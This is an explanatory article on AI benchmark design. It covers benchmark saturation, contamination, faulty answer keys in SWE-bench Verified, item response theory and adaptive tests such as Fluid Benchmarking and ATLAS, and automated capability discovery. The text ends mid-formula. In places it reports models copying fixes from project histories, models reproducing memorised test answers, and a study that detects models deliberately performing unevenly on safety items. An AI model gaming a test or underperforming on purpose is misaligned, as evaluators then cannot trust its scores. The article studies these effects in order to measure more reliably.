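# From fixed AI benchmarks to adaptive, long-running and forward-looking tests

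## How fixed benchmarks work and why they wear out

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The scoring rule turns a system's responses into a number, usually the share of items it got right. A multiple-choice science test is scored with a key of correct letters, and a programming test is usually scored with unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and check that it works correctly.

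Most benchmarks have been fixed sets of questions, the same for every system and unchanged over time. Once the questions are written, running the benchmark costs little and needs no human judge, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the measurement. Because every system answers the same questions, a gap between two systems' scores can't come from one of them getting easier questions.

A model's score also depends on the setup used to test it. A language model only produces text, so for practical tasks evaluators wrap it in a harness (or scaffold), software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a reference page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a simple harness. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the output, and acts again until it submits its work or reaches its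 text limit. In February 2026 the institute upgraded this harness, the test environments and the text limit, and scores on the same benchmark rose significantly.

### Four ways to fail

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed useful for longer than most, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses it as a representative example of a clearly saturated test. Sampling error is part of the problem. On a test of 500 items, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of items alone, so a lead of about one point can easily be noise.

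The damage is easiest to see by comparing the same models' scores on an old test and a harder replacement. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the coding company Cognition's announcement of a new model, gives scores for six recent models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. All six scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1, but their scores ranged from 20% to 58% on version 4. The order also changed. Cognition's SWE-2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 2.1, 92.8% to 89.9%, but trailed it on version 4, 27.3% to 57.9%.

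Stanford researchers warned in their 2026 AI Index that tests built to stay hard for years now wear out within months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. In the same article, the co-founder of the security company Armadin says its AI agents passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A fixed test on the public web is prone to it. A looser form of the problem needs no leaked answers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks similar to those in the test, which raises its score without showing how well the skill carries over to other work.

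Wrong answer keys also make a test saturate below 100%. If a fraction *f* of the items reject every legitimate answer, a perfect system scores 1 − *f*. Close to that ceiling, most of the remaining failures are faults in the test, and a model can pass those items only by guessing the key's wrong answer or by having seen it before.

The last weakness, poor construct validity, is harder to spot from the scores. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability that the test's makers claim to measure. Kapoor and colleagues rate multiple-choice tests low on it because people rarely ask models multiple-choice questions in ordinary use. Scores can also understate a model's ability. For example, an agent may fail a task it could otherwise have done because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

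### SWE-bench Verified

One programming test suffered from all four, and the company that had curated it published much of the evidence.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 items from 12 open-source software projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each item begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with one of the projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch. The others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The item counts as solved only if every test passes.

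Many of the items turned out to be vague or unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had three software developers review each of 1,699 items and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. People had good reasons to trust it because the problems were real, the model worked from what a project's maintainers would see, and humans had checked every item. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were flawed, which it considered relatively low. Scores on the test became a standard part of new model announcements.

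In February 2026 OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified as a measure of frontier coding ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test explained the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of those problems.

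The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a particular implementation detail. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that does the job under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description never requested. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, and its tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

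The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, which is well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% even though the audit did not cover the other 362. It also implies that a model relying only on the information in each problem would have struggled to score far above 84%, and the best models had already reached 81%.

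Some models had information that was missing from the problem statements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them needed a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, roughly as much as the best score rose in those six months, but nothing establishes that they explain the rise.

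To see how far the exposure went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three developers about every task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem statements for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training, and stopped reporting scores.

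OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it, on July 8 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI traced the faults in both benchmarks to the way developers write issues and tests. They write them for one another, often in the middle of a long conversation,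 and a test written to confirm one particular change is a poor way to judge other solutions.

### Would the maintainer accept it?

The audits dealt mostly with good patches that fail the benchmark's tests, while METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, looked for bad patches that pass them. It had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches as they would any proposed change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Because reviewers are inconsistent, the maintainers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their main code. They approved only 68% of those, and METR scaled the models' results to that figure.

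After the scaling, the rate at which maintainers would merge the patches was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Many of their complaints were about style and project standards, but some patches broke other code and some did not properly fix the issue.

These results are better evidence about the test than about what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a first review, and METR thinks better prompting could probably resolve many of the problems. The newest model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. There is also weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but the finding is no longer significant when the sample includes only models that were the best available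 at the time.

Cognition then built a benchmark around the maintainers' question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. The maintainers split their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and less important measures of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

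Several of the checks address faults that had undermined the older tests. A language model adapts the unit tests to the names the solution uses, which deals with the `get_annotation` problem. Any tests the agent wrote must fail on the original, broken code, to show that they detect the fault. Other checks limit which files a patch may change. The checks can be strict about small details. In one task the model had to route all warning messages through a new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long message through it and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would not have affected the remaining lines, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

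Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in closely related code, the agent should find and fix both. Cognition ran the same eight models on the new version and version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
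|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of the eight grew from 11 points to 28. The company sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how a coding benchmark turns out, but its own SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth.

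FrontierCode improves the answer key and construct validity, and Lu and colleagues keep the tasks unpublished to limit contamination. But it takes more work to build, with the first 150 tasks requiring more than 6,000 hours from experts. A language model also does part of the marking by interpreting a written criterion. FrontierCode is still a fixed question set. The best score on its 100 hardest tasks was 34.3% in June 2026. By October, the best score on a revised version was 54.6%, and a replacement had been released.

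### Giving up part of the recipe

So better items may only delay the point at which a benchmark wears out. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the usual format for reasoning benchmarks was no longer useful. In that format, the tasks were text only, they took an expert no more than several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and human experts could still do better than the AI. Epoch AI proposed giving up at least one of these four features.

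The easiest option is to drop the "text only" restriction. The institute's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part; the top models scored about 40%. Dropping the restriction to short tasks allows very large software projects, or long runs of a card game in which a player should improve with practice. For work that is hard to grade, the essay suggests borrowing institutions in which people already judge one another. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Kapoor and colleagues' open-world evaluations also deal with work that is hard to grade, using a few long real-world tasks judged mainly by close reading of what the agent did. The remaining option is to set problems that no human has solved, such as open questions in mathematics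 whose solutions a program can check.

The essay acknowledges that all this takes more time and money, but it says less about another drawback, which is that scores become harder to compare without these ingredients. Without an automatic key, two graders may disagree about the same work. When tasks last for weeks, few evaluators can afford to run enough of them for a stable average. Where no expert has succeeded, there is no human score to compare with the model's.

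### What a score has to support

Two scores are comparable if a reader can place them on the same scale, even when they come from different models, dates or versions of a test. How much must stay constant depends on the comparison.

To rank models on a single test, evaluators need to use the same items and the same harness, but they haven't always done so, even with fixed question sets. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. The missing items hardly matter. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out its 16 changes one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The harness can matter much more, which is a reason to prefer tables like the official SWE-bench leaderboard, where Willison reports that every model runs in the same harness.

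Scores on a new test can be compared with scores on an earlier one only if some of the same models were run on both or the tests share items. Otherwise, the record of progress stops where the old test saturated. Claude Opus 5.5's programming score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% because the test got harder, and readers can tell only because Cognition ran the same models on both versions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* accordingly lists the two versions as separate benchmarks.

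Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, meaning measured human performance on the same tasks, and matching conditions. Maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so 100% would have been the wrong yardstick for a model. Even with this baseline, METR declined to call its result a contest between AI and humans, because the humans had been able to revise their work.

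A fixed benchmark tests successive models on the same items until the models have become too capable for the items or have learned them. Newer evaluations vary the choice of questions, the length of the work, the environment, or the date on which the answer will be known. Each of these designs gives up some of the constancy that made the old scores easy to read, so interpreting the new scores requires knowing what varies and what stays fixed.

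## Choosing the next question from the last answer: Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS

Many questions in a fixed benchmark reveal little about a particular model because they are much too easy or too hard for it. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. Some medical and nursing licensing exams already test people this way.

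Two models that take such a test may have no questions in common, so their percentages of correct answers aren't comparable. Getting half of a hard set right is better than half of an easy set, but the percentages don't show by how much. Evaluators therefore need to place both the models and the questions on a single scale.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities. The two-parameter version gives the probability *P* that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

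*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, *P* is 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. If one test-taker is a unit below an item's difficulty and another is a unit above it, their chances are 12% and 88% when *a* is 2. When *a* is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, so the item does little to distinguish them.

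The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set the average ability in some reference group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above that group's average.

To find these numbers, evaluators start with a table of past results that has a row for each model and a column for each item. They find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table, a step called calibration. They then fix the item values, which gives them a calibrated item bank. A new model answers some of the items, and its estimated ability is the *θ* that best fits those answers.

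Unlike percent correct, this method gives items different weights. When two models answer the same items under the two-parameter formula, each model's estimate depends on the summed discriminations of the items it got right. An item with a wrong answer key usually has little effect, because strong models fail it about as often as weak ones, which gives it low discrimination.

### The most informative question

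Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item narrows the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model it is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

The product *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the outcome becomes predictable. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires total information of 25. For a model with an ability of 0, three kinds of item compare as follows.

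| Item | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 25 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 3 | 0.25% | about 0.01 | about 2,500 |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 | 50% | 0.0625 | 400 |

The item with a difficulty of 3 suits strong models but is almost useless here, because this model will nearly always fail it. The item with low discrimination has the right difficulty, but its answers are so noisy that it takes 16 such items to match one good item.

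An adaptive test estimates the model's ability, picks the unused item with the most information at that ability, scores the answer and updates the estimate, then repeats these steps. Suppose the bank has items with *a* = 2 at every difficulty, and the test starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve around 0. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model gets it right, the most probable ability rises to 0.52, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.52. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate drops to 0.17. The changes get smaller as answers accumulate. The test ends after a set number of items or once the standard error is small enough.

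### Fluid Benchmarking

Developers test a model many times during training, so long benchmarks take a lot of compute. The model also goes from guessing almost at random to being capable, so no small set of questions suits the whole run. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive test designed for this setting.

Fluid Benchmarking calibrated six benchmarks with results from 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The calibration set excluded the six models to be tested and their close relatives. The paper then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of the six models, taken from different points in training. It compared adaptive selection with two simpler methods that chose items at random. One reported the percentage correct, and the other estimated ability with the calibrated item values.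 This separates the benefit of the ability scale from the benefit of choosing items adaptively.

One measure was the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that tests a similar skill. The other was the score's total movement up and down during training, divided by its overall change, so a steadily rising curve would score about 1. Lower is better on both.

| Measure | Items per benchmark | Random items, percent correct | Random items, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
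|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 or more items, most of the improvement in predicted rank comes from the ability scale, and at 500 items adaptive selection adds almost nothing to this. The steadier training curves come mainly from adaptive selection. Earlier short tests based on item response theory gave every model the same subset of items. Critics complained that these tests made scores less stable, and Hofmann and colleagues confirmed it. A 100-item subset called tinyBenchmarks had a variation of 30.5, higher than that of 100 items picked at random.

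Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, a random 100-item test contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, while a Fluid test contained 0.01. The system avoided these items without being told which labels were wrong, because they have low discrimination and an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination.

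The ability scale also kept an old test useful for longer. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, one model's accuracy leveled off during the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability kept rising. The number of items needed for a given precision rose from about 20 at the start of a training run to more than 80 midway, which is a reason not to fix the test's length in advance.

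### ATLAS

ATLAS applies the same idea to finished models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used leaderboard results from more than 3,000 models, 90% of them for calibration and the rest for testing. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Their formula has a third item parameter, *c*, for the chance that even a very weak model guesses correctly:

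*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Fitting this formula to thousands of items at once takes too much computing, so the team split each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 items and calibrated them separately. Each block then had its own zero and unit. But every model had answered every item, so the team could shift and stretch the blocks' scales until the same models had matching abilities on all of them. This is linking by means of shared test-takers. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar kind of model to join whole benchmarks.)

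After the first item, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items instead of always taking the top one, so that it uses more of the item bank. It stops when the standard error falls to a target level, but it gives at least 30 items and no more than 500.

With a target of 0.1, ATLAS needed an average of 41 items from a HellaSwag bank of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157 (the mean absolute error), on a scale where the models ranged from about −3 to 3. A hundred random items gave an error of 0.240, and a 93-item subset from an earlier project, MetaBench, gave 0.514. ATLAS's advantage over random selection was smaller on WinoGrande, another test of common sense, where its error was 0.155 with 70 items, compared with 0.167 for 100 random items.

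These errors are larger than the stopping rule implies. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean absolute error would be about 0.08. It was about double that on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but 0.064 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Part of the gap may come from ATLAS using different estimation formulas for the short test and the whole bank. Calibration may also have contributed by overstating how informative the best items were.

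Li and colleagues also emphasize that ability and accuracy rank models differently. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on items that were harder and distinguished more sharply between models. Between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but that is a small move in a list of over 3,000. The correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.96 on HellaSwag and 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The shorter tests are therefore a stronger argument for ATLAS than the new rankings.

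### Extensions in 2026

Many tasks, such as summarizing or translating a text, are scored between 0 and 1 instead of as right or wrong. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) kept the same curve but used it to predict an average score, with the most random variation where that average is near the middle. Their test also stops early for models whose scores are clearly different and uses the remaining questions on close competitors. With 2% of the items, its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for a fixed set of highly discriminating items. The adaptive test and the fixed set each did best on four of the nine tasks.

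However, the fixed set was riskier to use with unfamiliar models. When the team calibrated on models from three developers and tested models from three others, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order on TruthfulQA. The adaptive test still ranked them mostly correctly.

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an existing bank of 2,815 unpublished multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students, with difficulties based on answers from more than 40,000 students. The adaptive test used an average of 37 questions for each of 38 language models, and its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full bank. An ability of 0 is roughly that of the average student, which provides a human baseline, although the researchers warn against reading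 the results as clinical ability. They also report that the short tests put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which is surprising because the tests had a standard error of up to 0.3 and many neighboring models differed by less than 0.05.

For safety tests, the gains depend heavily on the benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used Fluid Benchmarking to measure how often models respond safely. On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, 6 of the 5,694 items were enough for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, adaptive selection was no better than random. On SafetyBench, random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 when the researchers stopped at 3,000.

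Shorter tests save the most when each item is a long piece of work. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 public runs of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with estimates from all 500. Bulut also split each agent's ability into contributions from the language model, the harness and the particular pairing of the two. In the 35 runs with enough overlap to separate these contributions, the language model accounted for 81% of the variation and the harness for 14%. With so few runs, the plausible range for the harness was 2% to 39%.

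### Comparing models that saw different questions

Suppose one model gets half its items right on items of difficulty 1, and another gets half right on items of difficulty −1. The models' abilities are about 1 and −1, even though both scored 50% and they shared no items. The comparison works because the difficulties are already on one scale. The item values in the bank stay constant, and the comparison is only as accurate as those values.

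The percentage correct on an adaptive test can't replace the ability estimate, because the choice of items biases it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that choosing MMLU items for how informative they are raised the percentage correct by about 8 points over the full benchmark.

Item values can drift as models change. Suppose developers start training on material that makes every item in a bank one unit easier, while the bank still lists the old difficulties. Each new model's estimated ability will be one unit too high. Because the scale has no natural zero, evaluators can't distinguish this from a real one-unit improvement using the answers alone. Refitting the bank with newer models updates the difficulties but also resets the scale, so evaluators then have to link the new scale to the old one through shared items or shared models.

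Uneven changes are easier to catch, because the model fails some easy items while passing harder ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in models they had told to be extra cautious on only some items. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases, with a 10% false alarm rate.

Leaked items distort scores more on a short test. On 25 items with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a model with a true ability of 0 should get half right. If it has memorized five of the answers, it will get about 15 right instead of 12.5, and its estimated ability will rise to 0.2, an increase of one standard error. The same five leaked items would add half a percentage point to its score on a 500-item test. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could train specifically on items that an adaptive test is likely to choose. Random selection among the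 top items makes this harder, but every ATLAS test on a given benchmark opens with the same item. The benchmarks that ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking use are also public, unlike the medical bank.

A bank also stops working when a model is stronger than all its items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. An adaptive test sends a stronger model straight to those items but has no good basis for choosing among them. The medical bank shows an earlier stage of this problem, since its hardest item has a difficulty of 1.44 but the top models had abilities above 2. The best three models needed about 70 items each, while models with abilities near 0 needed about 23.

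Adaptive testing can therefore delay saturation, but new models will still need harder items. Calibrating those items normally requires models that can solve some of them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes avoiding this requirement with generated sequence problems, whose difficulty can be calculated from their mathematical structure before any person or system has solved them. This would suit puzzles better than programming or medicine, where nobody has a formula for difficulty.

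All of these comparisons assume that the items measure one main ability and that, once that ability is known, a model's answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another. Safety tests fit the first assumption poorly. Across eight of them, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one test often went with a lower score on another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the second assumption in results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When items are dependent, they carry some of the same information, and a formula that counts it twice gives standard errors that are too small.

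### Can the item values be trusted?

Human exams typically have thousands of test-takers, but AI benchmarks often have thousands of items and only dozens of models to answer them. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 29 models for the 11,435 items in SafetyBench, and they set 10 aside for testing. That left 19 answers per item to estimate its difficulty and discrimination, which may help explain why random selection did better on SafetyBench.

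*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) examined this problem with simulations, in which researchers know the true values and can check the estimates against them. It based the simulated data on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation tools under three versions of item response theory, across a total of 18,000 conditions.

The tools make different compromises. Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of abilities, averages over it and finds the item values that best fit the results. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Fluid Benchmarking uses, draws many plausible sets of values, which also shows how uncertain they are. The computation it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, according to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020). Variational inference is faster because it replaces the sampling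 with a simpler approximation. The newest tool, a pseudo-Siamese estimator, trains one neural network for the models and another for the items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to results from only 12 models.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical tools can become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones can produce unreliable item values and model rankings when there are few models, or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one, because the models in a comparison may come in clusters, such as several versions from the same developer.

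Bulut cites the study's finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item values well. The study recommends that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover the values they put in. Whether they can depends partly on how much they are trying to estimate. Bulut ran this check with a simpler formula that gives every item the same discrimination. With 27 or 54 simulated agents, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

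Discrimination is harder to estimate, and adaptive tests make the errors worse. If an item happens to separate a small group of models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The selection rule favors items with high estimated discrimination, so it also picks items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and calibrated the items on each. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that value in the other half. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

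This critique doesn't overturn the main results for Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS. Both did well on models outside the calibration set, and Fluid Benchmarking also predicted ranks on other benchmarks. They would have done poorly on those tests if the item values were mostly noise. Fluid Benchmarking also used prior assumptions to stabilize its 102-model calibration, and ATLAS had a much larger sample. The critique applies more strongly to claims about individual items, to standard errors, and to rankings of closely matched models. More data would help, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of models' answers to individual items, which most leaderboards reduce to a single score.

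### How far the comparison with human exams goes

In a position paper at ICML 2025, Zhuang and colleagues argued that AI evaluators should borrow methods from human testing. They wanted evaluators to estimate the value of each item and tailor the test to each model, instead of averaging scores over a fixed set of items. Hofmann and colleagues quote the paper's prediction that adaptive testing "will become the new norm in AI model evaluation."

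Later experiments support much of the practical case for adaptive tests, which usually need far fewer items for the same precision and can avoid many faulty items before anyone has identified them. But the comparison with human exams is weaker on calibration. The medical bank had more than 14 students per item, while SafetyBench had almost 400 items per model. Medical students also change little from one year to the next, so earlier students' answers remain a good guide to difficulty. New AI models can differ greatly from those used to calibrate the bank, and they may have trained on its questions.

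Adaptive testing makes the most sense for a benchmark that many models will take. Balkır and colleagues estimate that it takes about 70 model evaluations to save as much work as calibration requires, and Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark for a one-off comparison. For the strongest models, an item bank may need new items before the old ones have saved as much work as their calibration took.

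## Letting a model design the test: Automated Capability Discovery and Bloom

An adaptive test can only draw on existing items. Some newer systems instead use an AI model as an experimenter. It writes a task or scenario, runs the model under test (the subject) on it, reads the result and chooses what to try next.

Before models designed tests, people did. *Dynabench* (2021) describes an online platform where people write items to fool a current model, so the test gets harder as models improve. But stronger models also make the items harder to write. ANLI is a language-understanding dataset made this way, and in its later rounds crowd workers fooled the model less than one time in ten. In a similar project called Beat the AI, each valid item took longer to write when the model was stronger, and people did worse at answering the resulting items. An experimenter model can write thousands of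 items with little human effort, but the results then depend on which model writes them.

### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system that explores a model's abilities without a list of topics. It keeps an archive of tasks, which at first holds only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. Each round has four steps.

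1. The experimenter sees a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short Python program. The program contains the tasks, the instructions for the subject and a scoring method.
2. The experimenter checks its draft for errors. It also checks how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty.
3. Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the experimenter discards the proposal if it isn't "interestingly new" compared with them.
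4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The archive records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes.

If a task has one correct answer, the program checks it. For open-ended tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o acts as judge.

With GPT-4o as both experimenter and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end, so the search hadn't run out of new tasks.

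Human reviewers then checked the tasks and the scoring, and considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.86, a measure that combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of correct answers it passed. The judge passed slightly too many answers, and agreement was lowest on very difficult tasks, which matter most for testing a strong model.

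Two examples highlighted in the paper are debatable. In one supposed success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views. The views describe a block with a pyramid on top, but GPT-4o called it a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total. In one supposed failure, it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged, which a literal reading supports because no lowercase "dog" remained after the second step. A person still needs to read the tasks before drawing conclusions from them.

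The choice of experimenter made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the experimenter, with GPT-4o still as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many were more abstract, such as problems in "quantum-inspired" biology. The number of discoveries therefore depends on the experimenter as well as the subject, because the experimenter proposes the tasks and judges which ones count as new.

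To compare GPT-4o with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, Lu, Hu and Clune gave Llama the 1,330 tasks from the first run, with the same instructions and scoring. Llama did worse in almost every area, though the gap was narrower in creative writing. Reusing the tasks as a fixed question set makes the scores comparable. But the experimenter had tuned those tasks to GPT-4o, so some may have been far too hard for Llama. A new search with Llama as the subject found 1,395 tasks at a more suitable level, but the two models' results then came from different tasks.

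Later systems give the search a narrower purpose. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a domain into areas and specific capabilities. It then uses active learning to pick the next test by how much the result should improve predictions about the rest. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) extends the original prompts to ask for tasks that distinguish between models with different levels of expertise.

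### Searching is different from sampling

Automated Capability Discovery searches for new tasks suited to one subject model, so the share of these tasks that the model fails is not its failure rate in ordinary use. The search can show that a behavior exists, but estimating how common it is requires a sample of ordinary use.

If a behavior appears in a fraction *p* of scenarios, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* independent tries is

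1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

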